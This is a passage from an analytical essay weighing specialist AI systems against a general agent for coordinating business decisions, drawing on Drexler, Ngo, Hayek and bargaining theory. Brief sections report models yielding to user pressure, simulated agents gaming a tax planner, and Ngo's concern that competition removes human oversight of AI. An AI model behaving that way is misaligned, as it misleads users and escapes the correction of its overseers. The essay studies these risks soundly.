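Their point about limited resources can hold without the theorem, but it depends on how much the tasks share. Suppose that learning any one of five planning tasks takes 100 units of computing, 80 of which go to learning what all five share. Five separate specialists would need 500 units. A single system that learned the shared part once would need 180. If the tasks had nothing in common, it would also need 500.

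The researchers accept that training on several tasks can help when the tasks share structure. They also warn of "negative transfer", in which tasks compete for a model's capacity and learning one makes it worse at another. Only experiments can show which effect is larger for a particular set of business decisions. Alibaba's stock-ordering network suggests that decisions of one kind share plenty of structure, since it covers groups of products that used to need separate models. But it is little evidence that stock ordering and truck routing have enough in common for joint training to help.

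Goldfeder and colleagues add that a broad model could match a specialist if it developed specialised parts internally. Some language models already work this way, with one component that routes each piece of text to certain others. Drexler describes an early translation system with thousands of such parts, which came to handle different aspects of language during training without anyone assigning them. Drexler and the Goldfeder group both treat this as support for specialisation. But engineers trained all those parts together, for one objective, inside one system, so the example is weak evidence that five programs from five suppliers would work well together.

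Goldfeder and colleagues also want specialists to keep learning. Their goal is "Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence", a system that can learn to outperform people at anything people do, and can also learn useful tasks that are beyond people. They judge it by how quickly it learns. Most systems that companies use today would fail that test. UPS's routing program, for example, cannot learn to move parcels between drivers, so engineers would have to add that ability. To make learning fast, the researchers favour models that first learn general patterns from large amounts of unlabelled data and can simulate how the world will respond to an action. This looks a lot like a general learner that produces specialists when needed, which is close to what Drexler's development services would do.

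### Small experts under a light coordinator

Belova, Kansal and colleagues (2026) offer the most concrete design in *An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI*. Worried by the energy that large models use, they propose many small language models, each trained to be better than people in one field, an approach they call domain-specific superintelligence. A "lightweight, general-purpose" model would divide each request among the small models and combine their answers.

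They do not think a loose collection of experts would be enough, because the experts could duplicate work or rely on conflicting assumptions. In their example of diabetic kidney disease, the drug expert cannot check whether a medicine is safe until other experts have made the diagnosis and assessed the kidneys. The coordinator has to find such dependencies and call the experts in the right order. When the experts' answers constrain each other, the experts have to consult one another and revise them. A final stage checks the combined result, where possible using something other than the model that produced it, such as clinical guidelines in medicine or a simulation in engineering.

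With this arrangement, a company could replace one expert without retraining the others, and update each at its own pace. When something went wrong, it could often trace the fault to a particular expert, a bad division of the task or miscommunication between experts. The design could also include the kind of specialist system that companies already own. For example, a language model could call a forecasting program instead of guessing next month's sales itself.

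So far, most of the evidence is about individual specialist models. Belova and colleagues describe a medical model trained on more than 24,000 reasoning tasks built from a structured map of medical facts. On 3,675 questions from 15 areas of medicine, it clearly outperformed larger general models. A smaller medical model beat GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro on the hardest questions, though both now have successors. Good results on exam-style questions show that a small model can be an excellent specialist, but not that a group of such models could run a hospital or even agree on a treatment.

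The nearest thing they have to evidence about coordination is MasRouter, a system by other researchers that picks a suitable model for each job. They report that it improved performance by 1.8 to 8.2 per cent and used less computing. But in their own design, choosing a model is only part of the coordinator's work, and probably the easier part.

### How much the coordinator has to know

All these proposals assume that coordination is easier to supply than general ability. Drexler gives the best reason to believe this. He argues that the knowledge needed to manage a chemical plant has only limited overlap with what its chemists, engineers and accountants know. A manager can ask for a delivery date and a cost without being able to do the chemistry.

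Amazon's shadow price for warehouse space shows how little information specialist systems may need to coordinate, because one number stands in for every other product that might use the same shelf. But the coordinator takes little computation partly because engineers had already done the difficult work of recognizing that the products compete for space and deciding to handle that with a price.

The gas company could do something similar. While its plant has a small tank, a simple program could keep production and deliveries in step. If the company leased a much larger tank, production and deliveries would depend less on each other. The old rule would still work but would waste most of the benefit. Someone would have to notice that the tank had changed the relationship between electricity and freight. If an engineer does that, the company can keep its simple coordinator and pay for the engineer's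 time. A coordinator that noticed the change without help would have to understand something about tanks, power prices and trucks, and nobody has yet shown how small and cheap such a system could be.

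## The view that joining them takes a general agent

Once the gas company had the larger tank, it needed someone to notice that production and freight no longer affected each other in the same way. People who think specialists are not enough expect a lot of coordination to require noticing changes like this. Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, made much of their case in *Comments on CAIS*, a January 2019 reply to Drexler's report on AI services. Ngo was broadly sympathetic to the idea that services would replace people in most intellectually demanding jobs well before anyone built a single superhuman agent. But he thought that weak services would be hard to combine well enough to compete with such an agent, and that powerful ones would be hard to make safe.

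### Interactions that nobody foresaw

One argument starts from the messages that specialist systems exchange:

- Before specialists can work together, people have to decide what each one tells the others.
- People can only allow for the interactions they foresee, and some costly ones come as a surprise.
- So the coordinator has to be able to recognise a new interaction and change the arrangement, which takes a broad understanding of the business.

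Suppose the gas company's production and routing programs exchange data on tonnes and prices. The company then signs a hospital contract that requires drivers to clean any truck that last carried argon before loading it with oxygen. What the plants make on Monday now affects how many trucks are free on Tuesday.

Prices can deal with more of this than the argument suggests. Once the routing program includes the cleaning rule, it will offer less for oxygen on days when most of the trucks have just carried argon. The production program can respond to the lower price without any information about cleaning. But somebody still has to read the contract and add the rule to the routing program.

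At present an employee would do it. That works if such surprises come up twice a year, but less well if they come up every day. The argument depends heavily on how often they happen, and Ngo gives no figures.

In his own version of the argument, people don't understand thinking well enough to divide it up in the best way, so a system whose parts and connections they specify will perform worse than one that learns them in training. He accepts that the better system may still have separate parts. For the gas company, though, learning has much the same weakness as design. Amazon could replay the sales histories of a great many products, but the gas company has signed this contract only once, so an interaction that nobody foresaw is probably missing from the training data too. The coordinator would have to work out from general knowledge what the contract means for the trucks.

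The specialist could also stop when it meets something unfamiliar. A commenter on *Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, a 2023 blog post, suggests comparing each input with the training data and handing control to a simpler, trusted system if the input looks too different. A self-driving car can brake as a last resort. The gas company has no such fallback because the hospital still needs oxygen, so it would have to hand the decision to a person.

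### Acting and advising

The pseudonymous writer Gwern argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that AIs that act ("agent AIs") will do better than AIs that only give people information ("tool AIs"), and that competition will push people towards using agents. An agent can do whatever a tool can, since it can always limit itself to giving advice. It can also act without waiting for a person and choose which data to collect.

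If waiting for a person takes up a fraction *h* of the time needed for each decision, even an infinitely fast computer can make decisions at most 1/*h* times faster. For example, if the person takes half the time, decisions can be made at most twice as fast. This limit matters a lot for trading shares, but hardly at all for choosing where to build a plant.

People can also make the decisions worse. In "advanced chess", where people play with computer help, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. According to Gwern, by around 2007 human mistakes increasingly decided games, and some were as trivial as clicking the wrong square.

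A system that chooses its own data can need far fewer trials. Suppose a plant's cost per tonne jumps at some unknown level of output, and each trial run shows only whether the jump is above or below the level tried. Finding the jump to within a fraction ε of the range takes on the order of 1/ε trials at random levels, but only about log₂(1/ε) if each trial is at the middle of the remaining range. For a precision of one part in a thousand, that is roughly 1,000 trials against 10.

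Gwern's best-known example is AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. It first learned to predict human moves, then improved from professional to superhuman level by playing against itself. But AlphaGo can only play Go, and Amazon's stock-ordering network and Google's cooling controller are also narrow systems that act. So the argument supports specialists that act over specialists that advise, but provides little evidence about whether joining them takes a general agent.

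The argument for a general agent would be stronger if the most useful experiments crossed domains. The gas company, for example, has to move some production to find out how that changes its freight bill. A system in charge of both could arrange the trial, but so could an employee. Either would learn slowly, because a company that makes a new plan every four weeks gets only 13 trials a year. Gwern acknowledges that an agent needs enough data to learn when not to act, and enough time to make up for losses from exploring. Agents are also harder to build and can take much more computing to train.

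Choosing experiments may not require an agent. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) propose a "Scientist AI" that would explain events and estimate probabilities without pursuing goals. They argue that its predictions could be used to design experiments for people to carry out. The proposal is mainly about safety, and it is a research plan with no finished system to test. But it suggests that a coordinator could have very broad knowledge without being an agent.

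### Keeping the whole goal in view

Ngo also doubts that every complex task splits into parts. While writing his comments, he had to keep hold of an overall impression of Drexler's ideas, which drew on conversations, essays and his wider knowledge, and which kept changing. He couldn't see how one service would understand the ideas while another wrote the essay.

A long business plan could have the same problem. The plan changes as results come in, and the right change to one part depends on the purpose of the whole plan and on what the company has learned so far. Messages between specialists leave most of that out. If a plan does have this problem, one system has to keep track of the whole goal throughout.

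How convincing this view is depends on the decision. Thousands of people can build a gas plant that none of them fully understands, because drawings and specifications fix how the parts fit together. Deciding whether to build the plant is more like the case Ngo's essay describes, because news about one large customer could change which power contracts, sites and competitors are worth thinking about.

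The system that tracks the goal also doesn't have to be general. Praxair's planning model planned four weeks of production and routing at once, and it could do nothing else. But researchers had already written down its goal and options, which is much harder to do when the options are still emerging.

Ngo thinks services would need an "overseer" to combine them for new tasks. It would have to understand the world broadly and run long enough to carry out and monitor a complex plan. He guesses that Drexler would build the overseer out of limited services, and says the real disagreement would then be over how well such an overseer could compete.

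*When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail* (2026) finds that one agent with a library of skills can perform almost as well as a group of agents, with less delay and much less text to process. But once the library grows past a certain size, the agent gets worse at picking the right skill, especially when several skills are similar. An agent with separate procedures for rush, partial and repeat orders might have this problem. Sorting the skills into a hierarchy helps. Long-run tests in which AI agents manage a business are better evidence on whether one agent can stick to a plan.

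### Skills that carry over

People use many of the same mental abilities in most of their work. Ngo argues that if AI services also need similar abilities, combining them in one system will be more efficient, ideally one that picks up new tasks as quickly as people do. He says such a system would be the kind of general agent that AI safety researchers usually worry about, and no longer a service.

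Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Consolidating RLVR Capabilities Across Domains*, tested how well skills combine in two fairly small language models. They trained separate specialists in mathematics, science, coding, following instructions and using workplace tools, then tried three ways to get all five skills into one model. The first adds together the changes that training made to each specialist. The second trains a single model on all the data at once, and the third uses the specialists to teach a single student model.

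| Average score on eight tests | 4-billion-parameter model | 8-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 57.0 | 42.0 |
| Five specialists, each in its own area | 63.9 | 53.8 |
| One model, adding the specialists' changes | 63.7 | 53.7 |
| One model, training on all the data | 62.3 | 54.6 |
| One model, learning from the specialists | 63.3 | 53.2 |

A single model can therefore hold all five skills with little loss of performance, but only one of the six combined models beat the specialists on average. Training on mathematics raised the science score by about 5 points, nearly as much as training on science did. In the 8-billion-parameter model, mixed training beat the mathematics specialist by about 7 points on two sets of competition problems. But tool use, the area closest to office work, gained almost nothing from training on the other skills, and training on instructions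 tended to harm it.

*Vintix II* (Polubarov, Lyubaykin and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to physical operations. The researchers trained one model on 209 simulated control tasks in ten domains, including building climate, driving and robotics, then gave it a few demonstrations of tasks it had not trained on. On a scale where random actions score 0 and the demonstrator scores 100, the model scored 92 on one set of building-control tasks and 78 on another.

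That is impressive for a single model, but the new tasks came from the same ten domains. The model also has separate input and output networks for each group of tasks that share the same measurements and controls, so it would probably need more training to handle a new type of machine. It handles only one task at a time. Even if learning to cool buildings made it better at driving, that wouldn't show that it could make two linked decisions together.

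### Foundation models and Drexler's reassessment

Large language models strengthened this argument. *Updating Drexler's CAIS model* criticises Drexler's report for leaving out foundation models, which developers train once on very broad data and then adapt to particular tasks. The post excuses the omission because the report came out shortly before GPT-2, one of the early large language models. But it reads the report as implying that developers would train a separate model for each task, which would be extremely wasteful.

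In the post's illustration, a general model costs $999 billion and adapting it to each task costs another $1 billion. Automation would then come much more suddenly than with separate models, because nearly all the money is spent before the first task is automated.

According to the post, specialists will probably still survive, because large general models cost more to run. A company could compress an adapted model until it was just good enough at translation. A chief executive's job might benefit from as much generality as possible, so there would be less reason to compress a model that did that job. On this view, coordination would be one of the last jobs to go to a narrow system.

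Two commenters argue about whether GPT-4 had already proved Drexler wrong. One points out that its many copies share the same memories and largely the same values, so they are closer to one unified system than to Drexler's collection of services. The other replies that each copy only answers a request and does not work with the rest towards a long-term goal. The gas company would still need to coordinate identical copies, because the one scheduling production and the one routing trucks would have different data and objectives.

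Drexler reassessed his own position after four years of progress in language models. He had expected specialised systems to provide specialised services, but one model could now translate, summarise documents, write code and answer medical questions. He conceded that this significantly, though not decisively, weakened his argument that a single system with so many functions would be too complex. General agents also looked easier to build to him than he had thought.

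He still thought his overall picture fitted the facts quite well. Developers were adapting general models to specific jobs through further training and instructions, so general ability was making specialisation easier. He knew of no persuasive argument that one powerful agent would be more valuable than a set of task-focused ones.

This is a reasonable defence of services but not of narrow systems, because these services are general models doing narrow jobs, like the agents behind Tomašev and colleagues' financial report. Drexler also expected the most versatile services to interpret what people want and coordinate other models, which is most of what his critics want a general agent to do.

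### Training specialists first

*SEAgent* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, August 2025) compared specialists and generalists more directly. The researchers used a model that looks at screenshots and operates a computer by mouse and keyboard. They wanted it to learn five programs without human examples: a code editor, an image editor, a media player, and software for slides and documents.

One language model generated practice tasks, starting with simple ones and making them harder as the agent improved. A second model reviewed each attempt and classified steps as having helped or having caused a failure. Training then made the helpful steps more likely and the harmful ones less likely. The researchers repeated this for three rounds, after which the gains levelled off.

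They first trained a separate specialist for each of the five programs, and tried training one generalist on all five from the start. Then they collected 3,500 successful runs by the specialists and trained a fresh copy of the original model to imitate them. This new generalist then practised on all five programs.

| System | Tasks completed, average of five programs |
|---|---|
| Original model | 11.3% |
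| Generalist that only imitated the specialists | 27.9% |
| Generalist trained directly | 30.6% |
| Five specialists, each on its own program | 32.2% |
| Generalist that imitated the specialists, then practised | 34.5% |
| Humans | 74.5% |

The final generalist beat the relevant specialist on every program, though by only 0.7 points on slides. With imitation alone, the generalist did worse than even the one trained directly. The researchers think the final version gained common sense that carries over between programs. It also had a round of practice that the specialists didn't, which may explain part of the difference, although the specialists were no longer improving much.

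Other experiments don't always produce the same ranking. *RM-OPD* (2026) trained models to judge answers about mathematics, code and safety. A generalist that learned from specialists beat one trained on mixed data in all three areas, but it beat the specialists only on safety. In the tests by Wu and colleagues, students came close to their specialist teachers but didn't beat them on average. So training specialists first can be a good way to produce a generalist, but not a reliable way to produce one that beats the specialists.

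This is relevant to operations in a limited way. Companies do much of their planning in ordinary software, so an agent that can learn unfamiliar programs could place orders or start a routing program without engineers building a special connection. SEAgent suggests that one agent could learn several such programs without losing skill in any of them.

It does not show that the agent would make better joint decisions. "Combined" here only means that each task went to the specialist for that program, and the specialists never had to work together. A human expert could finish each task in fewer than 20 steps, and Sun and colleagues leave workflows that last for hours to future research. The agent could also practise as often as needed. But a company that lets a customer's tank run dry cannot start the week again, and it may take months to find out whether a cheaper delivery plan lost it a contract.

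### What the coordinator has to be

A general agent would have little reason to do everything itself. It could call a routing program for the trucks and a solver for the power stations, and language models can now write some of the optimisation models that solvers need. People who think a general agent is necessary can therefore accept that specialist systems will keep making most of the individual decisions, because their view only requires the coordinator to be general.

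There is some evidence that generalists don't always displace specialists. In *Economy of Minds* (2026), AI agents bid against one another for work on financial research tasks. When the researchers added a generalist with access to all four tools, the specialists still won many of the auctions. The researchers think this happened because the generalist's limited instructions had to cover everything from searching company filings to checking calculations, while each specialist's instructions suited one job. However, winning an auction doesn't prove that an agent did the work best. These specialists were also narrow only in their tools and instructions, whereas a routing program can do only one kind of task.

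A more capable general model may not be a better coordinator either. In *AGI Requires a Coordination Layer on Top of Pattern Repositories*, Chang (2026) thinks language models need a separate layer that checks their reasoning, records their commitments and decides when they should revise or refuse an answer. In his tests, some newer models in the GPT-5 series gave in to pressure from users more often than less capable ones. Those tests were about judging cause and effect, not running a company, and OpenAI has since released GPT-6 Astra. Still, a purchasing agent that accepts a bad delivery date because a supplier insists on it would be a poor coordinator, however well it understood the contract.

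Both sides could accept a language model that reads the hospital contract, adds the cleaning rule to the routing program and stops. Drexler would have people call on the model again when they need it, but Ngo expects competition to remove those people. He argues that once a chief executive can no longer improve on an AI's advice, the company has no reason to keep the chief executive, and it may leave the AI in charge with an open-ended goal such as maximising shareholder value. Drexler agreed with Ngo that this would be dangerous.

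## The view that dispersed knowledge and conflicting goals limit any such system

People who hold the third view think dispersed knowledge and conflicting goals would limit a single general agent as much as a group of specialists. An AI that replaced the gas company's chief executive would still depend on people it did not control. Drivers would know things that nobody had entered into a computer, customers would have reasons to hide how much they could pay, and the local council might care more about emissions than about cheap oxygen. Most of the arguments for this view come from economics, and some are more than 70 years old.

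### Knowledge that nobody has written down

In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), the economist Friedrich Hayek replied to colleagues who thought a central board could plan a whole economy. He agreed that if one mind had all the facts about what people wanted and what resources there were, finding the best plan would be a matter of logic. But each person knows only a small part of those facts, and people's beliefs often contradict each other.

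Hayek was mainly thinking of knowledge of "the particular circumstances of time and place". A shipper makes a living by knowing which steamers are about to sail half empty. Someone in a factory knows that a machine is idle. A gas company driver might know that laundry vans block the hospital's loading bay on Thursday mornings.

A central board would have to work from statistics, which lump together things that differ in location or quality. A figure of 300 tonnes of oxygen in storage doesn't show that 100 of those tonnes are at a plant with a broken pump. The facts also keep changing, so the board couldn't collect them once and keep to a single plan. Businesses stay supplied because people adjust every day, for example when one supplier steps in after another fails to deliver.

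Hayek wanted to leave decisions to the person on the spot and let prices carry the outside information that person needs. If tin becomes scarce, its price rises and the people who use it buy less, without needing to know whether a mine has closed or someone has found a new use for tin.

Hayek's argument is a problem for any coordinator that tries to collect every fact and issue orders, whether it is a committee, a solver or a general agent. It is also a problem for a specialist program that needs facts nobody has given it. The routing program, for example, will send a truck to the hospital on Thursday morning unless the driver has told someone about the vans. But the argument does not count against joining specialist systems as such, because a market is also a coordinator, and Hayek admired it because each participant needs to know so little.

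### Lange's computer

The Polish economist Oskar Lange, one of Hayek's opponents, argued in the 1930s that a socialist government could imitate a market by trial and error. It would start with any set of prices, raise a price whenever demand exceeded supply and lower it whenever supply exceeded demand. By the time he wrote *The Computer and the Market*, published in 1967 after his death, he thought trial and error was unnecessary because a computer could solve the equations for supply and demand in less than a second. The market looked to him like "a computing device of the preelectronic age". He also noted that markets are slow, that their prices swing, and that they may never settle.

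Lange admitted some economic problems were too large for any computer. He also said forecasts for consumer goods would need checking against what people bought. Computers have since become far more powerful, and a grid operator can now make joint calculations that the industry once considered hopeless.

But Lange was answering the objection that nobody could solve thousands of equations at once. "The Use of Knowledge in Society" (1945) is about where the numbers in those equations come from. A faster computer does not supply missing local information, such as what is blocking a loading bay.

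### Can AI move the knowledge to head office?

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) give a more serious reply in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*. They think companies have left decisions to local managers partly because head office couldn't obtain what the managers knew, and partly because it couldn't have processed it all. AI may weaken both reasons. It can read old paper records, learn experts' habits from recordings of their work, and find patterns no person has noticed. It can also work directly with data on millions of individual sales, which reduces the need for the crude totals Hayek complained about.

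Their model has a head office and two local managers, such as the managers of two cafés in a chain. If the managers cannot pass on their knowledge, they should own the cafés. An owner has more reason to learn what the neighbourhood likes to eat, because she could still profit from it if she fell out with the chain.

If the knowledge can move, the answer depends on two numbers. One, λ, is how many times more a manager's extra effort produces when head office runs both cafés together. The other, α, is the fraction of that effort's value that she could get without head office, compared with working with it on her café alone. Central ownership is sure to do better if

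$$\lambda > 1 + 3\alpha$$

For example, if a manager could get a fifth of the value on her own, running the cafés together has to make her effort more than 1.6 times as productive.

For a chain of *N* cafés whose head office can process information from only *K* of them, the condition becomes

$$\lambda > \frac{N}{K}\left(1+\frac{N+1}{N-1}\,\alpha\right)$$

With 20 cafés and the same value of α, if the head office can handle only 5 of them, central ownership is sure to win when λ is above about 4.9. If AI lets the head office handle all 20, that threshold falls to about 1.2. Central ownership can also win at lower values of λ, because the formula's condition is sufficient but not necessary. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig do not estimate λ or α for any real company.

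Some companies have successfully centralized local decisions. In the 1980s the biscuit chain Mrs. Fields had a program at headquarters that told each shop when to mix dough, when to bake and when to hand out free samples. Walmart connected its stores to headquarters by satellite from 1987, and central managers decided what each one would stock. The four largest US retailers have also grown from less than 15 per cent of the market in the 1970s to more than 40 per cent today. This trend is consistent with the argument for centralization, but companies also grow by buying competitors, so it is weak evidence about whether headquarters has the knowledge it needs. Mrs. Fields and Walmart are better evidence, and both used fairly narrow systems.

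In a published response, *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, the economist Avi Goldfarb argues that AI could have the opposite effect. Head offices also have unwritten knowledge, for instance about marketing and supply chains. If AI makes that knowledge available to everyone, a local restaurant owner could forecast demand and manage stock as well as a chain does, and would have less reason to join one. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that knowledge can also move outwards, but they still expect central control to prevail where decisions strongly affect one another, as they do for the gas company with its small tank.

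Hayek's points about the limits of a single mind and about statistics are much weaker than they were in 1945. His point about facts that nobody has recorded yet holds up better. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig concede that AI can fail in rare situations for which there is little data, and that local decisions may work better in turbulent times. They expect these exceptions to shrink as AI improves, which may be right, since a microphone on a broken pump would give head office as much information as the operator gets by listening.

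Someone still needs a reason to gather new information, though. If head office takes over a café along with everything its manager knows, it knows what customers liked last year but needs someone to learn what they like this year. The condition on λ allows for this, because it marks the point at which a manager has more reason to make that effort under head office than as an owner. The model leaves out the case where a manager or another company knows the answer but would rather not share it.

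### When honesty doesn't pay

Suppose the gas company could sell a spare tonne of oxygen to a steelworks. The company knows what the tonne would cost to supply and the steelworks knows what it would be worth, but each has a reason to mislead the other. The company gets a higher price by exaggerating its cost, and the steelworks gets a lower one by playing down its need.

Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that no negotiating procedure can fully solve this problem. Their theorem covers one buyer and one seller who are bargaining over one item. Each knows only its own figure, and the ranges in which the two figures might lie overlap, so neither can be sure beforehand that a deal is worthwhile. No procedure can then do all of the following:

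- make honesty each side's best choice when the other side is honest
- leave neither side expecting to lose by taking part
- work without money from outside
- produce a trade exactly when the item is worth more to the buyer than to the seller.

Suppose the cost and the value can each be anywhere from $0 to $100, with every amount equally likely. If the oxygen costs $40 to supply and is worth $60 to the steelworks, a sale would create $20 of benefit. The steelworks would have no reason to understate its value if it always paid exactly the seller's cost, and the gas company would have no reason to exaggerate its cost if it always received exactly the buyer's value. But a coordinator that promised both would collect $40 from the steelworks and pay the gas company $60, losing $20, the full benefit of the sale.

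The textbook chapter *Myerson-Satterthwaite Theorem* puts this more generally: honesty from both sides costs twice what the trade creates. The smallest subsidy that would produce every worthwhile trade is

$$\int_{a_2}^{b_1} \bigl(1-F_2(t)\bigr)\,F_1(t)\,dt$$

Here *F*₁(*t*) is the chance that the seller's cost is below *t*, and 1 − *F*₂(*t*) is the chance that the buyer's value is above it. The integral runs from the buyer's lowest possible value, *a*₂, to the seller's highest possible cost, *b*₁. In this example, the integral and the average gain from trade are both $16.67 per meeting.

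Without a subsidy, the two can do no better than to each name a price and trade at the average if the buyer's is higher. A sensible seller will ask for two thirds of its cost plus $25, and a sensible buyer will offer two thirds of its value plus $8.33. They then trade only when the value exceeds the cost by at least $25. If the gas company's cost is $40 and the steelworks' value is $60, the gas company asks for $51.67, the steelworks offers $48.33, and the sale falls through.

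| How they trade | Smallest gap at which they trade | Meetings that end in a trade | Average benefit per meeting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every worthwhile trade, with a subsidy | any gap | 50% | $16.67 |
| Best possible without a subsidy | $25 | 28% | $14.06 |
| Through a broker who maximises its own profit | $50 | 12.5% | $8.33 |

The best unsubsidised procedure misses almost half of the worthwhile trades, but these are the least valuable, so it loses only about 16 per cent of the benefit. If a company controlled the only channel between buyers and sellers, and its software maximised the company's profit, half of the benefit would be lost.

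The coordinator needs two numbers from parties who gain by misreporting them. More computing power does not remove this obstacle, because the theorem covers every possible procedure, including one that a superhuman AI might invent. Giving each side its own AI negotiator wouldn't remove it either, since a better negotiator is also better at misreporting.

More information can help. The gas company's costs depend heavily on the price of electricity, which is often public, so an AI might estimate them fairly closely. If both sides could be sure that the cost was between $30 and $45 and the value between $55 and $70, they would always gain from trading at a fixed price of $50. The theorem would not apply because the ranges would no longer overlap. But a company that knows this will be careful about who sees its data.

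The theorem has other limits. Myerson and Satterthwaite show that a fixed price can work perfectly if each side's figure can take only two values. According to the textbook chapter, the loss for each trader shrinks towards zero as the number of buyers and sellers grows, and trade can also be efficient when the parties choose a quantity instead of trading a single item. Garratt and Pycia, in *Efficient Bilateral Trade*, find that two parties can also trade efficiently if their dislike of risk, or the effect of wealth on their choices, is strong enough. This exception probably matters more to a family selling a house than to a steelworks buying a week's oxygen. The theorem remains a standard starting point, and Figueroa (2026), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Multi‐Asset Bilateral Trading*, considers it for deals that cover several assets at once, such as collections of patents.

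The theorem also helps to explain why coordination is easier inside one company. Earlier economists had shown that a procedure can be honest, efficient and free of subsidy if some participants might expect to lose. A company can require its production and delivery departments to accept an expected loss, but a supplier can refuse to take part. Bergemann and colleagues propose extending Amazon's planning method to suppliers, but somebody would have to fund the payments that keep those suppliers honest, and perfect results may cost more than they are worth.

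### Whose objective?

In the cases so far, every party has known what it wanted. Lange's computer was meant to start from an objective the planners had already chosen, such as the fastest growth in national income. A company can similarly tell its software to maximise profit, but a government has to choose between the aims of people who disagree.

Suppose three equally large groups in a region rank three plans for its power supply:

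| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Households | cheap | clean | reliable |
| Environmental groups | clean | reliable | cheap |
| Factories | reliable | cheap | clean |

Two of the three groups prefer the cheap plan to the clean one, two prefer the clean plan to the reliable one, and two prefer the reliable plan to the cheap one. Each plan therefore loses a majority vote to one of the others, and even an AI with a perfect model of the power grid could not determine which plan the groups collectively prefer.

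In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that the trouble isn't peculiar to majority voting. He considered every rule for turning individual rankings of three or more options into one collective ranking, and asked for four things:

- The rule gives a consistent ranking, without circles, whatever rankings people start with.
- If everyone prefers one option to another, the collective ranking does too.
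- The collective ranking of any two options depends only on how people rank those two.
- No one person's preferences always decide the result, whatever everyone else wants.

For any finite group of two or more people, no rule meets all four conditions.

Good collective decisions are still sometimes possible. If the options lie along a line, like the size of a carbon tax, and everyone prefers options nearer to their own favourite, majority voting gives a consistent ranking. A program could also use more than rankings, by asking how strongly each group feels and adding up the answers. But then somebody has to decide how much cleaner air for one family is worth a $100 higher bill for another, and each group has a reason to exaggerate.

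Specialist and general agents face the same limit here. Either could work out what each power plan would cost and whom it would affect, which would help the people who have to choose. But a claim that an AI found the "best" policy depends on an objective that someone picked, and people who lose out under that policy may reasonably object to that objective.

### People respond to policy

Even a government with a settled objective has to predict how people will react to its policies. In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas criticised the models that governments used to compare economic policies, an argument now known as the Lucas critique. The models relied on patterns in past behaviour, but people had behaved that way partly because of the policies then in force. A new policy could therefore change the behaviour on which its predicted benefits depended.

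Suppose, for example, that electricity demand peaks at six in the evening, so the grid operator raises prices from six to seven. If enough people then set their cars to start charging at seven, the peak moves to seven. A program trained only on records from before the price change would not have predicted this.

Amazon's researchers made this kind of assumption when they replayed the company's sales history as if demand did not depend on how much stock the company ordered. That is fairly safe for most products, since few shoppers know or care how much Amazon has ordered. The same assumption would be much less safe for a tax, because people change their behavior in response to taxes, and some hire accountants to help them do it.

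*The AI Economist* (2020) tried to deal with this by simulating the responses. The researchers built an artificial economy in which AI agents learned to earn income while an AI planner learned to tax it, all without any initial knowledge of economics. The planner could see public information, including each agent's income and resources, and set a schedule of rates resembling US federal income tax. The agents adapted to the tax, and the planner adjusted it in response.

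Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2021) reported the results in a later paper with the same main title. In very simple economies, the planner found the best tax, which theorists can calculate for such cases. In more complicated economies, it achieved a substantially better trade-off between equality and productivity than the tax systems the researchers compared it with, even though the agents learned to game the planner's taxes without being programmed to.

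This was an advance on predicting from past data because the simulated taxpayers could change their behaviour, but only in ways the simulation allowed. Real taxpayers can also move abroad, hire a lawyer or vote the government out. The researchers also chose the measures of success, so the planner did not have to settle any disagreement about how much equality is worth. A follow-up, *Building a Foundation for Data-Driven, Interpretable, and Robust Policy Design* (2021), calls the work a proof of concept and does not endorse using the learned policies for actual policymaking.

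These experiments are five years old. Someone repeating them today could have large language models play the taxpayers, which might make the responses more realistic. They would still need to compare those responses with what people do when a real tax changes, and governments rarely change taxes in ways that let researchers isolate the effect.

### Slow adoption

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have a more practical reason for doubt. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology* compares AI with earlier general technologies such as electricity, which took a long time to change how people worked. In his slides on the essay, Narayanan distinguishes inventing a method from turning it into products, and both from the slow process of people adopting those products and adapting to them. Fast progress in AI models is progress in invention, and he sees a big gap between a model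 and a useful product.

The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, a later essay by the same pair, lists some of the things that slow AI adoption, including building products, changing how organisations work and dealing with regulation. According to the magazine Prospect, the two expect AI to take decades to transform most fields. They note that hospital systems for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, often failed in real use. Self-driving cars have also taken longer than expected because so many unusual things happen on roads.

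The history of specialist systems gives this view some support. The US grid operator PJM took up to five years to adopt its new scheduling method, even though a trial had shown savings and nobody disputed the aim of cutting costs. A system that made joint decisions for a grid, its gas suppliers and the local hospitals would need agreement from far more people.

The blog post *AI is Not Normal Technology*, by oliviahelens, is probably the best reply. It accepts that the effects of AI may arrive gradually at first, but denies that this makes AI continuous with past technologies. The point has some force for joint decisions. PJM's new method could only schedule power stations, so its next improvement required another project. Once a utility has approved a general agent and connected it to its systems, the next use might require only new instructions. Adoption could then be slow for the first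 few uses and quick afterwards.

Managers could also start relying on AI without any formal change. *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer*, a post on a discussion forum, describes an interview in which Narayanan himself seems to foresee chief executives leaving most or all of their big decisions to AI systems, and questions whether that would be normal. If chief executives did this, AI could be making joint decisions for many companies while hospitals and power grids were still running trials, because no regulator has to approve a chief executive's decision to take advice.

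Slow adoption therefore affects when AI might make such decisions, but it is little evidence of how good they could eventually be. Some of the delay is also useful. A public hearing about a new power line is slow partly because it gives residents a chance to dispute what the planners are trying to achieve. Farrell and Shalizi (2026), in *AI as Social Technology*, criticise writers who expect AGI to do away with human institutions and leave only progress.

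## When separate optimisers reach the joint optimum

Separate computer programs can coordinate through a price, much as Hayek's tin users do. Since about 1960, mathematicians have worked out when a price is enough, when the programs must exchange more, and when the joint calculation stays hard whatever they exchange. Most of these results assume that the programs share one objective and report their costs honestly.

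### Two plants and one power supply

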